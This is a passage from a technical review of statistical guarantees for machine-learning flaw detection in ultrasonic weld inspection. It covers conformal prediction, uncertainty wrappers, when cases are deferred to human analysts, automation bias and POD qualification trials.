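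The bound follows from ranking the new scan's score for its true label together with the 99 calibration scores. If every order of the 100 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land at each rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In that case it is no higher than q, and the set contains the true label. The formula uses n + 1 because the ranking includes the new case. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to decide when to warn a flight crew, so that the share of missed warnings stays below a chosen rate.

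The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a practical tutorial, applies it to any pre-trained model. A poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee no longer holds if the team also uses the calibration cases for other choices, for example if it tests two models on them, keeps the one with the smaller error and then calibrates it on the same cases.

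The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent cases from a single source are exchangeable, and so are cases chosen at random from a fixed batch. If a factory has 100 welds and cuts open 99 at random to get their true labels, the last weld is exchangeable with the others. If it instead cuts open the 99 that are easiest to reach, the last weld may differ from them, and the proof no longer applies.

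### What a set tells the analyst

A set with both "flaw" and "non-flaw" means that neither label can be ruled out at the chosen level, not that the two are equally likely. With q = 0.70, a scan gets both labels whether its flaw confidence is 0.31 or 0.69. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which applies the method to railway signalling equipment, treats a single label as high confidence and several labels as a shortlist of possible failures. The shortlist is most useful early on, when the signals of different failures still look alike.

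Single labels are correct less often than the 95% rate for all sets. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so if 50 of 100 scans get both labels, all five expected errors fall among the other 50, and only 90% of those single labels are correct.

A set can also be empty. If the model makes no more than four mistakes on the 99 calibration cases, q is at most 0.5. With q = 0.40, a label needs a confidence of at least 0.60, so a scan with 0.55 and 0.45 gets neither label. Empty sets count towards the 5% of errors. They indicate an ambiguous or unusual scan. If a program displays one as a blank field, a user could think that there is no flaw.

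For a model that sizes cracks, the score can be the absolute error |y − μ|, where μ is the predicted depth and y is the true depth. If the 95th smallest of 99 errors is 1.2 mm, the interval is μ ± 1.2 mm for every crack. Dividing each error by the ensemble's spread s changes the score to |y − μ|/s and the interval to μ ± q·s, where q is the 95th smallest score. This interval is wider where the networks' predictions differ more. This is one way to rescale spreads that need it, such as Pyle's.

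A team mainly worried about undersizing can use y − μ as the score, which gives an upper limit of μ + q and no lower limit. The true depth is no greater than this upper limit in at least 95% of cases.

The interval can still miss a particular kind of crack every time. Five networks sized the earlier 5 mm crack at 4.0 mm with a spread of 0.2 mm, so a q of 3 would give an interval from 3.4 to 4.6 mm, which excludes the true size. The 95% guarantee can hold despite such misses if these cracks are rare enough.

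### What the average hides

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall, but possibly for none of those under 25. In inspection, the group without coverage could be the scans that contain flaws. If these make up 1% of all scans, a system that always reports "non-flaw" has 99% coverage and 99% accuracy but misses every flaw.

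Calibrating on a random sample may not prevent this. If 1% of scans contain flaws, a sample of 99 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the limit then depends only on clean scans.

The team can fix this by calibrating each class separately. They rank the scores of the held-out flaws to set one limit, and the scores of the held-out clean scans to set another. A new scan's prediction set includes "flaw" if that label's score is within the flaw limit, and "non-flaw" if that label's score is within the clean limit. On average, at least 95% of flaws then have "flaw" in their set. The team can also choose a different error rate for each class, such as 1% for flaws and 10% for clean scans.

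This guarantee requires a minimum number of held-out flaws. With 19, the rank for 95% is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the limit is the worst score among them. With 18, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th score. The method then has to put "flaw" in every set, which is valid but useless. In general, an error rate of a requires at least 1/a − 1 held-out flaws, so a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

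Even when there are enough flaws, the sets may be large. Suppose the lowest flaw confidence the model gives to any of 19 flaws is 0.02, for a cut inside a weld. Every scan with a flaw confidence of 0.02 or more then has "flaw" in its set. If 30% of clean scans reach that level, analysts have to review that 30%.

With only 19 flaws, the true coverage can also fall well below 95%, because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without tied scores, the true coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution. When the limit is the worst of n scores, the chance that the true coverage is below c is cⁿ. With 19 flaws, coverage has a 38% chance of being below 95% and a 14% chance of being below 90%. With 99 flaws and the 95th score as the limit, the chance of coverage below 90% falls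 to 2.5%.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the one calibrated model a team actually has. One of its examples is aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have few data for some regions. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a similar correction that uses a stricter rank. With 99 calibration cases, a team that wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of future cases must use the 98th score instead of the 95th.

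The table gives the smallest number of independent flaws for each kind of guarantee. The last column comes from solving cⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Share of flaws covered | Flaws needed for an average guarantee | Flaws needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

*Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) examines this problem with high safety levels on ImageNet, which has plenty of labelled photographs. Few inspection teams have enough examples of real flaws to go beyond the second row of the table.

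The guarantee also averages over the flaws in the calibration set, so a system could meet it by covering every deep crack while missing most of the shallow ones. A POD trial, by contrast, measures detection by flaw size. Mondrian conformal prediction extends the class-by-class method to other groups fixed in advance, such as cracks less than 3 mm deep. Each group needs at least 19 calibration flaws of its own for a 95% guarantee.

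### Many images, few flaws

The numbers in the table refer to flaws, and a single flaw can appear in a hundred B-scans. The 406 flaw images from Sun and colleagues' training plate showed only four saw cuts.

In an extreme case, all images of the same flaw get the same score. Suppose a team calibrates on 406 images of four flaws, about 100 of each, and wants 95% coverage. The formula selects the 387th score, which belongs to the worst of the four flaws. A fifth flaw from the same source is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, so it has a one in five chance of being worse than all the others. The true coverage is therefore 80% instead of the calculated 95%.

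Real images of a flaw differ somewhat, so the loss would usually be smaller. But the images are not exchangeable, because those of the new flaw form a group and none of them is in the calibration set. Scanning in finer steps would produce more images without solving this problem.

The team can solve this problem by giving each flaw one score. If an inspection counts a flaw as found when at least one of its images has "flaw" in its prediction set, that score should be the lowest among the flaw's images. Sun and colleagues' specimens A to D contain 18 flaws, one too few for a 95% guarantee even if the developers had used none of them for training. Pyle's real images came from fewer than 30 manufactured defects, so they could support an average guarantee of at most 29/30, or about 97%.

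Even separate flaws may not be independent. Flaws in the same pipe share its grain structure and were often made by the same method. If the system is meant for new pipes, each pipe counts as one independent case, so four pipes provide only four cases, however many flaws they contain.

### A guarantee for each scan

An engineer who has to decide about one weld would prefer a guarantee for that scan to an average over all scans. Such a guarantee requires that, for every possible scan x, the prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − a, whatever distribution the data came from. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that no useful method can meet this condition when inputs vary continuously, because its intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

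Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in their textbook by making a tiny change to the data. After the change, one case in a million is an arbitrarily chosen scan x with a crack 50 mm deep. A calibration set of 99 cases has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a case, so the method almost always works from the same data as before. But scan x has practically no chance of arising in any other way, so its true depth is now always 50 mm, and a 95% guarantee for x requires the interval to include 50 mm at least 95% of the time. Since the method almost always has the same data in both situations, its interval for x must include 50 mm nearly as often in the original one. The same argument applies to 500 mm, or to any other depth.

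For a classifier, the same proof shows that each label must be in the set at least 95% of the time, whatever the scan looks like. The theorem does not strictly cover digitised scans, which can take only a finite number of values. But an array of 80,000 measured values will hardly ever occur twice, so the team still has no calibration cases that exactly match a new scan.

A weaker aim is to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. One crude solution is to require an overall error rate of at most a × δ, where a is the error rate allowed in each group. Even if all the errors fell in one group, its error rate would be at most a. With a = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the method needs 99.5% overall coverage. To protect groups as small as 1% of cases, it needs 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues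 proved that no method can do substantially better than this solution or a randomised version of it.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews these limits and similar results for the average or median answer at a given input. All of them apply to methods that assume nothing about how the data behave. If similar scans tend to have similar answers, methods that use nearby cases can approach a guarantee for each scan as the amount of data grows, but the team has to justify that assumption.

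Separate limits are feasible for groups fixed in advance. An inspection team could set one limit for scans of plain metal, one for scans inside the weld and one for scans from the far side of the weld. The limit for scans inside the weld would then apply to the saw cut in the weld of plate B. It would probably produce many sets with both labels, which is the right result for a group that the model classifies poorly.

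### When the parts differ from the calibration set

If new scans come from a different source, exchangeability fails and the 95% no longer holds. Weighted conformal prediction can repair this in some cases. Suppose the mix of scans changes, but the relation between a scan and its true answer stays the same, a situation known as covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how much more common such scans are in the new job:

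w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability density of scan x in the calibration data, and q(x) is its density in the new job. The team sorts the scores as before but adds up the weights instead of counting cases. The limit is the score at which the sum reaches 95% of the total weight. This total includes the weight of the new scan.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration scans show plain metal and 10 show welds, but half the scans in the new job show welds. Each plain scan then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each weld scan has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The calibration weights add up to 100, and a new weld scan brings the total to 105. The calibration weights, added from the lowest score up, have to reach 0.95 × 105 = 99.75. This takes all 100 scans, so the limit is the highest score in the set. Without the shift, the limit would have been the 96th lowest score. If the share of welds in the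 new job were slightly larger, there would be no finite limit.

The proof assumes that the team knows the weights, but the team usually has to estimate them. It also requires that every kind of scan in the new job could have occurred in the calibration data. If the calibration set contains only 45-degree scans, no weights can correct for a change to 60 degrees, because there are no 60-degree scores to weight.

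If only the proportions of flawed and clean scans change, the weights depend on the label instead. For a calibration set with 50% flaws and a job with 1%, the weights are 0.02 for flaws and 1.98 for clean scans. The true flaw rate in service is rarely known, but class-by-class sets don't require it. Their guarantee holds within each class, so it survives a change in the proportions as long as flaws and clean scans each look the same. The class-by-class method is therefore well suited to mockups, which have a surplus of flaws.

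For gradual changes of an unknown kind, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed weights that favour the most relevant cases, such as recent scans. These weights bring coverage closer to the target but do not guarantee that coverage reaches it.

### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany developed a different kind of bound. Their paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) separates uncertainty caused by the limits of the model itself, by poor input data, and by use outside the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) proposes wrapping the model in a component that estimates the model's uncertainty in each situation.

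*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper works. The developers first list quality factors that people can understand, such as rain or a dirty lens for a car's camera. For an ultrasonic scan, these could be the height of the back-wall echo, the noise level and the side of the weld. The developers then run the model on labelled cases and record each case's quality factors and whether the model's answer was right. From these records, an algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors, which groups together cases with similar error rates.

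Next, the developers run a fresh set of labelled cases through the tree and count the errors in each group. The set has to be representative of the intended use. The wrapper reports an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level, which allows for small groups. For k errors in n independent cases, the standard binomial bound u at 95% confidence solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

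where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. In other words, if the true error rate were u, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k errors or fewer. A group with no errors in 300 cases gets a bound of 1.0%, and one with six errors in 300 gets 3.9%. With no errors in only 30 cases, the bound is 9.5%.

An inspector would get a single label, such as "non-flaw", with an error rate of at most 3.9% for scans of this quality. The tree also shows why a bound is high, for example because the back-wall echo is weak. As before, 300 images of one weld do not count as 300 independent cases.

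The error rate also counts both missed flaws and false calls, so a team that wants to bound the miss rate has to apply the formula to flaws alone. With no misses among 59 flaws, the bound is just under 5%, which agrees with the table above.

Inputs outside the scope need separate treatment because the calibration data contain no evidence about them. A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the input lies outside the intended scope. For traffic sign recognition, it might compare the car's GPS position with the region for which the developers built the model. The wrapper then combines this probability with the bound for the quality group. A cautious way to do so is to treat every result outside the scope as wrong. If the chance of being outside is r, the combined uncertainty is

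1 − (1 − r)(1 − u)

With r = 10% and u = 2%, this gives 11.8%. The binomial proof covers only u. The estimate of r depends on the scope rules, or on a detector of foreign data with the weaknesses already described. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to blood samples and left out the scope part because all the samples were within the intended scope. An inspection company could not assume that every weld is within scope.

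Another weakness is the sharp boundary between groups. A pedestrian 14.9 metres from a camera and another at 15.1 metres may get very different uncertainties. Gerber and colleagues tested five alternatives on simulated street scenes, and all of them softened the boundaries. Random forests looked the most promising, but they were harder to interpret than a single tree and took longer to run. Some components of the Brier score improved while others got worse.

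### Uses in industrial inspection

Recent industrial work mostly concerns visual defects and electrical signals rather than ultrasonic scans of welds. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) identifies defects on silicon wafers from patches of the wafer map. For each type of defect, it calculates one limit from calibration wafers that have the defect and another from those that do not. It thus applies the class-by-class method to several labels at once. A rare defect therefore needs 19 examples of its own for a 95% level, however many wafers the factory has scanned.

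The system uses the limits to certify labels, so some labels remain undecided. If no scanning step meets the condition, an ordinary convolutional network can classify the wafer from the patches already collected. This adds no scanning time, but the conformal guarantee does not cover this network's answer. A system that checks its labels after every patch can certify a wrong one at any step, so a limit calibrated only for the last patch would not bound the error of the whole process.

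*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) deals with models that outline defects in images. A yes-or-no measure of coverage suits this task badly, because an outline can be partly right. The paper uses conformal risk control, which bounds the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of defect pixels that the outline misses. If R is that share averaged over n calibration images, developers lower the model's detection threshold until

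(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ a

With 99 images and a = 0.10, R can be at most 9.1%. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the missed share on them is at most 10% on average. A model that misses one defect in ten completely and outlines the others perfectly would still meet this bound.

The same paper mentions work by Saboury and Uyguroglu that adds conformal prediction to an autoencoder for finding visual anomalies. If the calibration set contains only normal images, this is close to the earlier way of setting a detector's threshold on valid data. With 99 calibration images, the software raises an alarm when at most four of them have a reconstruction error equal to or higher than the new image's. The proof limits false alarms to 5% of normal images on average, but it does not cover missed anomalies.

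A system calibrated for 95% coverage can still produce sets that miss the truth more than 5% of the time, even in the long run. With 99 independent calibration cases, there is a 44% chance that the system's true failure rate is above 5%, although it will usually not be far above. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025), for example, overstates the guarantee by explaining 95% coverage as meaning that no more than 5% of the sets will fail to contain the truth.

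The software can also make sets larger than necessary. *pyconformal* (2026) reports an audit of several conformal prediction packages, in which most coverage tests used synthetic data. One common method, adaptive prediction sets, adds labels from the most to the least probable until their combined confidence reaches a limit. In a test with ten classes and a target of 90%, the default version in the package MAPIE covered 97.5% of cases. Its sets were about 20% larger than those of a randomised version, which sometimes leaves out the last label to bring coverage closer to the target. The same type of method in another package, PUNCC, covered 99.2%. These defaults are conservative, but larger sets give analysts more scans to review. A team should therefore report average set size along with coverage, separately for flaws and clean scans.

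## When should a case go to a human analyst?

A case remains unresolved when the prediction set contains two labels, the interval is wide, or the contact check fails. The inspection team can then measure again, size the flaw by a conventional method, refer the case to an analyst, or treat the part as flawed.

The best choice depends on the source of the doubt. Measuring again helps if the fault was in the measurement, such as a dry patch under the probe. Rerunning the model on the old scan doesn't help, because a frozen model returns the same answer. If the networks in an ensemble all detect a crack but predict different depths, an inspector can look for the faint echo from the crack's tip and calculate the depth from it. In a 29 mm plate, a tip echo from 24 mm down means that a crack rising from the bottom surface is 5 mm deep.

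Treating the part as flawed requires no new data. Engineers put the largest plausible crack into the fracture calculation. If the part passes with a 6 mm crack, they don't need to know whether the true depth is 3 mm or 6 mm. If the part fails the calculation, the owner may repair a sound part.

### Rejected inputs and uncertain results

When the input checks reject a scan, the software should report no result for that area, and the team should count it as not inspected. A "non-flaw" label computed from a scan without contact is not evidence about the metal, but it may still influence an analyst who sees it. The analyst needs the reason for the rejection instead, such as "no back-wall echo between 120 and 150 mm".

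An uncertain result from a valid scan can still help. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses a wafer automatically if one defect class is reliable enough, offers two classes if it is uncertain between two that look alike, and otherwise sends the wafer to a human. For a weld, a similar system might report "crack or echo from the weld root", which gives the analyst a specific question to answer.

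### The cost of a miss and the cost of a review

The usual starting point is Chow's rule, under which a classifier gives its most probable answer only when its confidence is high enough. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on this kind of selective prediction, states that a system should answer only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of deferring.

Suppose the model labels a scan "non-flaw", but the probability of a flaw is p. If a missed flaw costs C and a review costs R, accepting the label has an expected cost of pC. Assuming for now that the analyst never makes a mistake, the team should refer the scan when

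p > R/C

If a missed flaw costs as much as 10,000 reviews, the limit on flaw probability for skipping human review is 1 in 10,000. A "non-flaw" label with a confidence of 0.999 leaves a flaw probability of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

Analysts do make mistakes, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* includes their error rate in its break-even thresholds. If the analyst misses a share e of the flaws under review, a review costs R + peC on average, and the condition becomes

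p > R / [C(1 − e)]

With e = 0.2 the limit rises slightly, to 1 in 8,000. With e = 0.9 it is 1 in 1,000, and if the analyst never recognises a flaw, no referral is worth its cost. If the analyst's false calls lead to needless repairs on 1% of clean scans, and each repair costs as much as 100 reviews, the average cost of reviewing a clean scan doubles.

The rule needs a value of p that is accurate near 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure that accepted scans contain flaws no more often than that, a team would need to examine about 30,000 independent accepted scans and find no flaws, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A single flaw would raise the requirement to about 47,000. The team would also need a more reliable way to check for flaws, such as cutting the metal open. Sun and colleagues' training plate supplied only 288 clean images, all from one weld.

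An indirect estimate takes fewer cases. If a share π of all regions contains a flaw, and the model fails to flag a share m of those, the flaw rate among unflagged regions is πm divided by the share of regions left unflagged. A team that tests 59 independent flaws and misses none can be 95% sure that m is below 5%. If one region in 1,000 contains a flaw and the model leaves 97% unflagged, the rate is then at most about 1 in 19,000, which meets the limit. If one region in 200 contains a flaw, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 3,900, which does not meet it. This method avoids the need for 30,000 cases, but it relies on an assumed flaw rate, which few owners know, and on test flaws that are as hard to detect as those in service.

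### How many cases should the model decide?

A team can also choose the threshold by measuring how the error rate changes as the model decides fewer cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, defines coverage as the share of cases that the model decides and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. In conformal prediction, coverage instead means the share of sets that contain the truth. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

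For example, a team might sort 1,000 labelled scans by confidence and count the errors among the most confident ones.

| Scans the model decides | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 950 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

Referring the 50 scans the model is least confident about removes half the errors. If the team can tolerate an error rate of 1%, it might refer 200 scans and let the model decide the other 800. But six errors in 800 are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. A team that wants 95% confidence in a rate below 1% would have to refer half the scans, as in the last row.

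The curve counts every error equally, so it can hide missed flaws. If 15 of the 1,000 scans contain a flaw and all six errors in the third row are misses, the model has accepted 40% of the flaws as clean, even though the selective risk is only 0.75%. A second curve for flaws alone would show this.

The team should choose the threshold on validation data, fix it, and then count errors once on the test data. Otherwise it could set the threshold just above the model's most confident mistake in the test set. The accepted cases would then contain no errors, however poor the model was.

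Even a well-run test may leave the accuracy of accepted predictions uncertain. The surface defect classifier in *RobustDefect-LLM* referred every prediction with a confidence below 0.90 to an analyst, which was 237 of 270 test images. All 33 accepted predictions were right, but the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%. The referred predictions included both of the model's errors and 235 correct answers. A lower threshold might have reduced the number of reviews, but using these results to pick one would mean tuning it on the test data.

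### When the aid is wrong

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested how people check automated inspection results (NDT is another name for NDE). Seventy trainees received seven eddy current images of a weld with 36 real defect indications, along with reports supposedly produced by an automated aid. Bertović planted seven errors in the reports: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

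On average, the 68 trainees in the analysis failed to correct 1.75 of the three misses, one of the two wrong sizes and one of the two false alarms. Every trainee accepted at least one error. Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that only 39% measured every indication, although the procedure required it. Those who accepted more than one miss had zoomed in on fewer indications.

Half the trainees had read that the aid was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct", but the wording made no measurable difference to how they rated it. Warnings may work better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a classification experiment in which 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others.

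The experiment had no group without the aid, so it does not show whether the trainees would have done better alone. They also had no experience in data evaluation, and studies of radiologists disagree about how much experience protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers, false flags strongly affected inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced ones rated a scan as unremarkable.

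Small obstacles in the software can add to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An inspection program could have the same effect if it lets analysts accept a label with one click but requires a written justification to overrule it.

### Flaws in unflagged areas

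Researchers call it an error of omission when someone overlooks a problem because the automated system gave no alert. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that nuclear safety reviewers may come to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that there is no problem. Adding a second reviewer may not help. In experiments Stein cites, teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that the automation had not flagged.

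Bertović's trainees could see the whole image, but in the procedure that Czeszumska (2025) outlines for EPRI in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, the analyst reviews only the flagged areas and so never sees a flaw that the model doesn't flag.

*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* takes the opposite approach for concrete bridge decks in Japan. The software displays possible cracks, but inspectors remain responsible for the close visual examination. This preserves an independent check but loses most of the time inspectors would save by reviewing only what the software flags.

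Analysts can review a random sample of unflagged regions instead of all of them, although finding no flaws in 3,000 regions would only support a flaw rate below about 1 in 1,000. A second, different kind of detector can also search the same data. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic et al., 2025) combined a model trained to recognise defects with another that looks for anything unusual, and identified 36 manufactured defects in two carbon-fibre parts, with the human operator moved to a supervisory role. The second detector helps most if it misses different flaws from the first.

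### Too little trust

People also reject correct results. In Bertović's experiment, 71% of trainees changed at least one size that the aid had measured correctly. Working with the aid's reports, they raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. Bertović suspects that some had misunderstood the sizing task, so distrust may not fully explain the changes.

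The evidence is mixed on whether frequent false calls make analysts ignore a model. In one of the earlier experiments that Bertović reviews, the researchers suggested that operators don't trust aids with a reliability below about 70%. In another, people relied on the aid too much whether its reliability was 60%, 75% or 90%. In Bertović's own experiment, trainees who noticed an error early accepted fewer of the aid's errors (2.9 of seven) than those who noticed one later (4.1), and they did not wrongly change more of its correct results. But these trainees saw only two false alarms, which is very different from a shift in which nearly every flag is harmless.

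Radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that this was partly why the predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. Second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than from a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified, and final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

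### Does showing the uncertainty help?

Showing people a confidence score changes which recommendations they accept, but it does not reliably improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better. The users struggled with the same cases as the AI.

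The saw cut inside the weld of plate B could be such a case, because its weak echo may be hard for a person to recognise too. An analyst can help more if the referral includes information the model didn't have, such as a scan from the other side, the weld drawing or the previous inspection. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, contextual information improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not.

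A display can also reduce confidence without improving anything else. Users in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, and their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. If a referral is meant to provide an independent judgement, the analyst should probably record it before seeing the model's score.

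Some ways of presenting a model's output have helped people. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks, and participants made better decisions. Conformal sets have also improved the joint performance of people and AI by narrowing the choices. This could help an analyst choose between a crack, a pore and an echo from the weld's shape, but not if the set contains both "flaw" and "non-flaw". Explanations also helped in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which included an experiment on inspecting electronic products at a Siemens factory. They may help less when the model is wrong. In a clinical experiment that Stein cites, biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference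 was not statistically significant.

### Is the analyst a real safeguard?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are trained searchers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that no target is present.

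Conventional inspection has this problem too, and a good model reduces it. Suppose one region in 1,000 contains a flaw, and the model flags 3% of regions, including 95% of the flaws. About one flagged region in 32 then contains a flaw, so the analyst sees flaws about 30 times as often as in the raw data. EPRI also expects less fatigue. Czeszumska gives a review time of 2 minutes for each opening in a reactor lid, instead of 90 minutes of uninterrupted, focused work. Analysts could use the time saved for a second, independent review. These benefits are plausible, but they do not show how many flaws analysts miss. The US regulator's agenda for its January meeting with the industry (NRC, 2026) includes an industry talk titled "Human Factors and AI for NDE".

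Referring more cases can cause the system to find fewer flaws. In the example above, an analyst who misses 10% of flagged flaws finds 85.5% of all flaws (0.95 × 0.90). If the team lowers the threshold until the model flags every flaw and 30% of all regions, only one flagged region in 300 contains a flaw. If the analyst's miss rate then rises above 14.5%, the system finds fewer flaws than before, even though the analyst reviews ten times as many regions. Because e depends on how many harmless cases the analyst has to review, the cost rule leaves out this effect if it treats e as fixed.

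A team has to measure the analyst's miss rate under working conditions. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds recorded images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this also makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback. An inspection company could insert recorded flaw echoes into its scans, as long as the software removes them before anyone makes a decision about the part. In *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, feedback on hits and misses appeared to improve the probability of detection, but only nine inspectors took part. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so planted cases are not necessarily better than a second reader.

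Analysts may also need regular practice without the model to keep their skills. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at spotting abnormalities on their own.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate mistakes in the AI's output instead. For a weld, the software could remove the flag from a known flaw and record whether the analyst still finds it. An analyst who checks only flagged areas would fail every such drill. Under that procedure, a planted flaw that keeps its flag would test whether the analyst recognises flaws in the flagged areas. Finding 59 of 59 such flaws would again support a miss rate below 5%, provided the planted echoes are no easier to recognise than real ones.

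## How are these systems qualified for safety-relevant inspection?

Qualification covers the whole inspection system: the equipment, the written procedure, the software and the analysts. Most of the evidence comes from running that system on metal samples with known flaws.

In the United States, the qualification rules grew out of leaks in boiling water reactors that inspections had failed to prevent. EPRI Journal recounts that EPRI, the NRC and the reactors' owners first set up a joint training and testing programme. The NRC later decided that this was not enough and proposed formal requirements for every reactor. These are now in Appendix VIII of Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code. Inspectors, procedures and equipment must all pass tests on samples containing flaws.

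### What a POD trial measures

In a POD trial, a team runs the system on flaws of known size and records which ones it finds. It then fits a curve that rises with flaw size a, often

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)))

where the results determine b₀ and b₁. If the fitted curve passes through 50% at 2 mm and 90% at 3 mm, it gives 98% at 4 mm and 2% at 1 mm. Engineers usually quote a more cautious size than 3 mm, the one at which the lower 95% confidence bound on the curve reaches 90%.

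A second type of trial uses the strength of each signal instead of a hit or miss. *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (Lindgren, 2023) gives the minimums from the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, which are 40 flaws for a signal-strength trial and 60 for a hit/miss trial. A classifier's confidence score is a poor substitute for signal strength because it flattens out near 0 and 1, so a flaw classifier will normally need at least 60 flaws.

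Both methods assume that larger flaws are easier to find, but on pipe C, Sun and colleagues' network recognised a smaller share of the images of the largest crack than of the smallest. A rising curve fitted to such results would overstate the chance of finding the largest cracks.

A simpler trial uses flaws of about the same size and tests whether the POD is at least 90%. If the POD were exactly 90% and detections were independent, the chance of finding all n flaws would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29. A lower POD would make the chance smaller. So if a system finds 29 out of 29, either its POD is above 90% or the trial produced a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Engineers call this 90% detection at 95% confidence.

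A trial that allows one miss needs 46 flaws, and one that allows two needs 61. The team has to choose the number of flaws in advance. If it starts with 29, sees one miss and then adds 17 more, a system with a POD of exactly 90% has two opportunities to pass, and its chance of passing rises to 7.2%.

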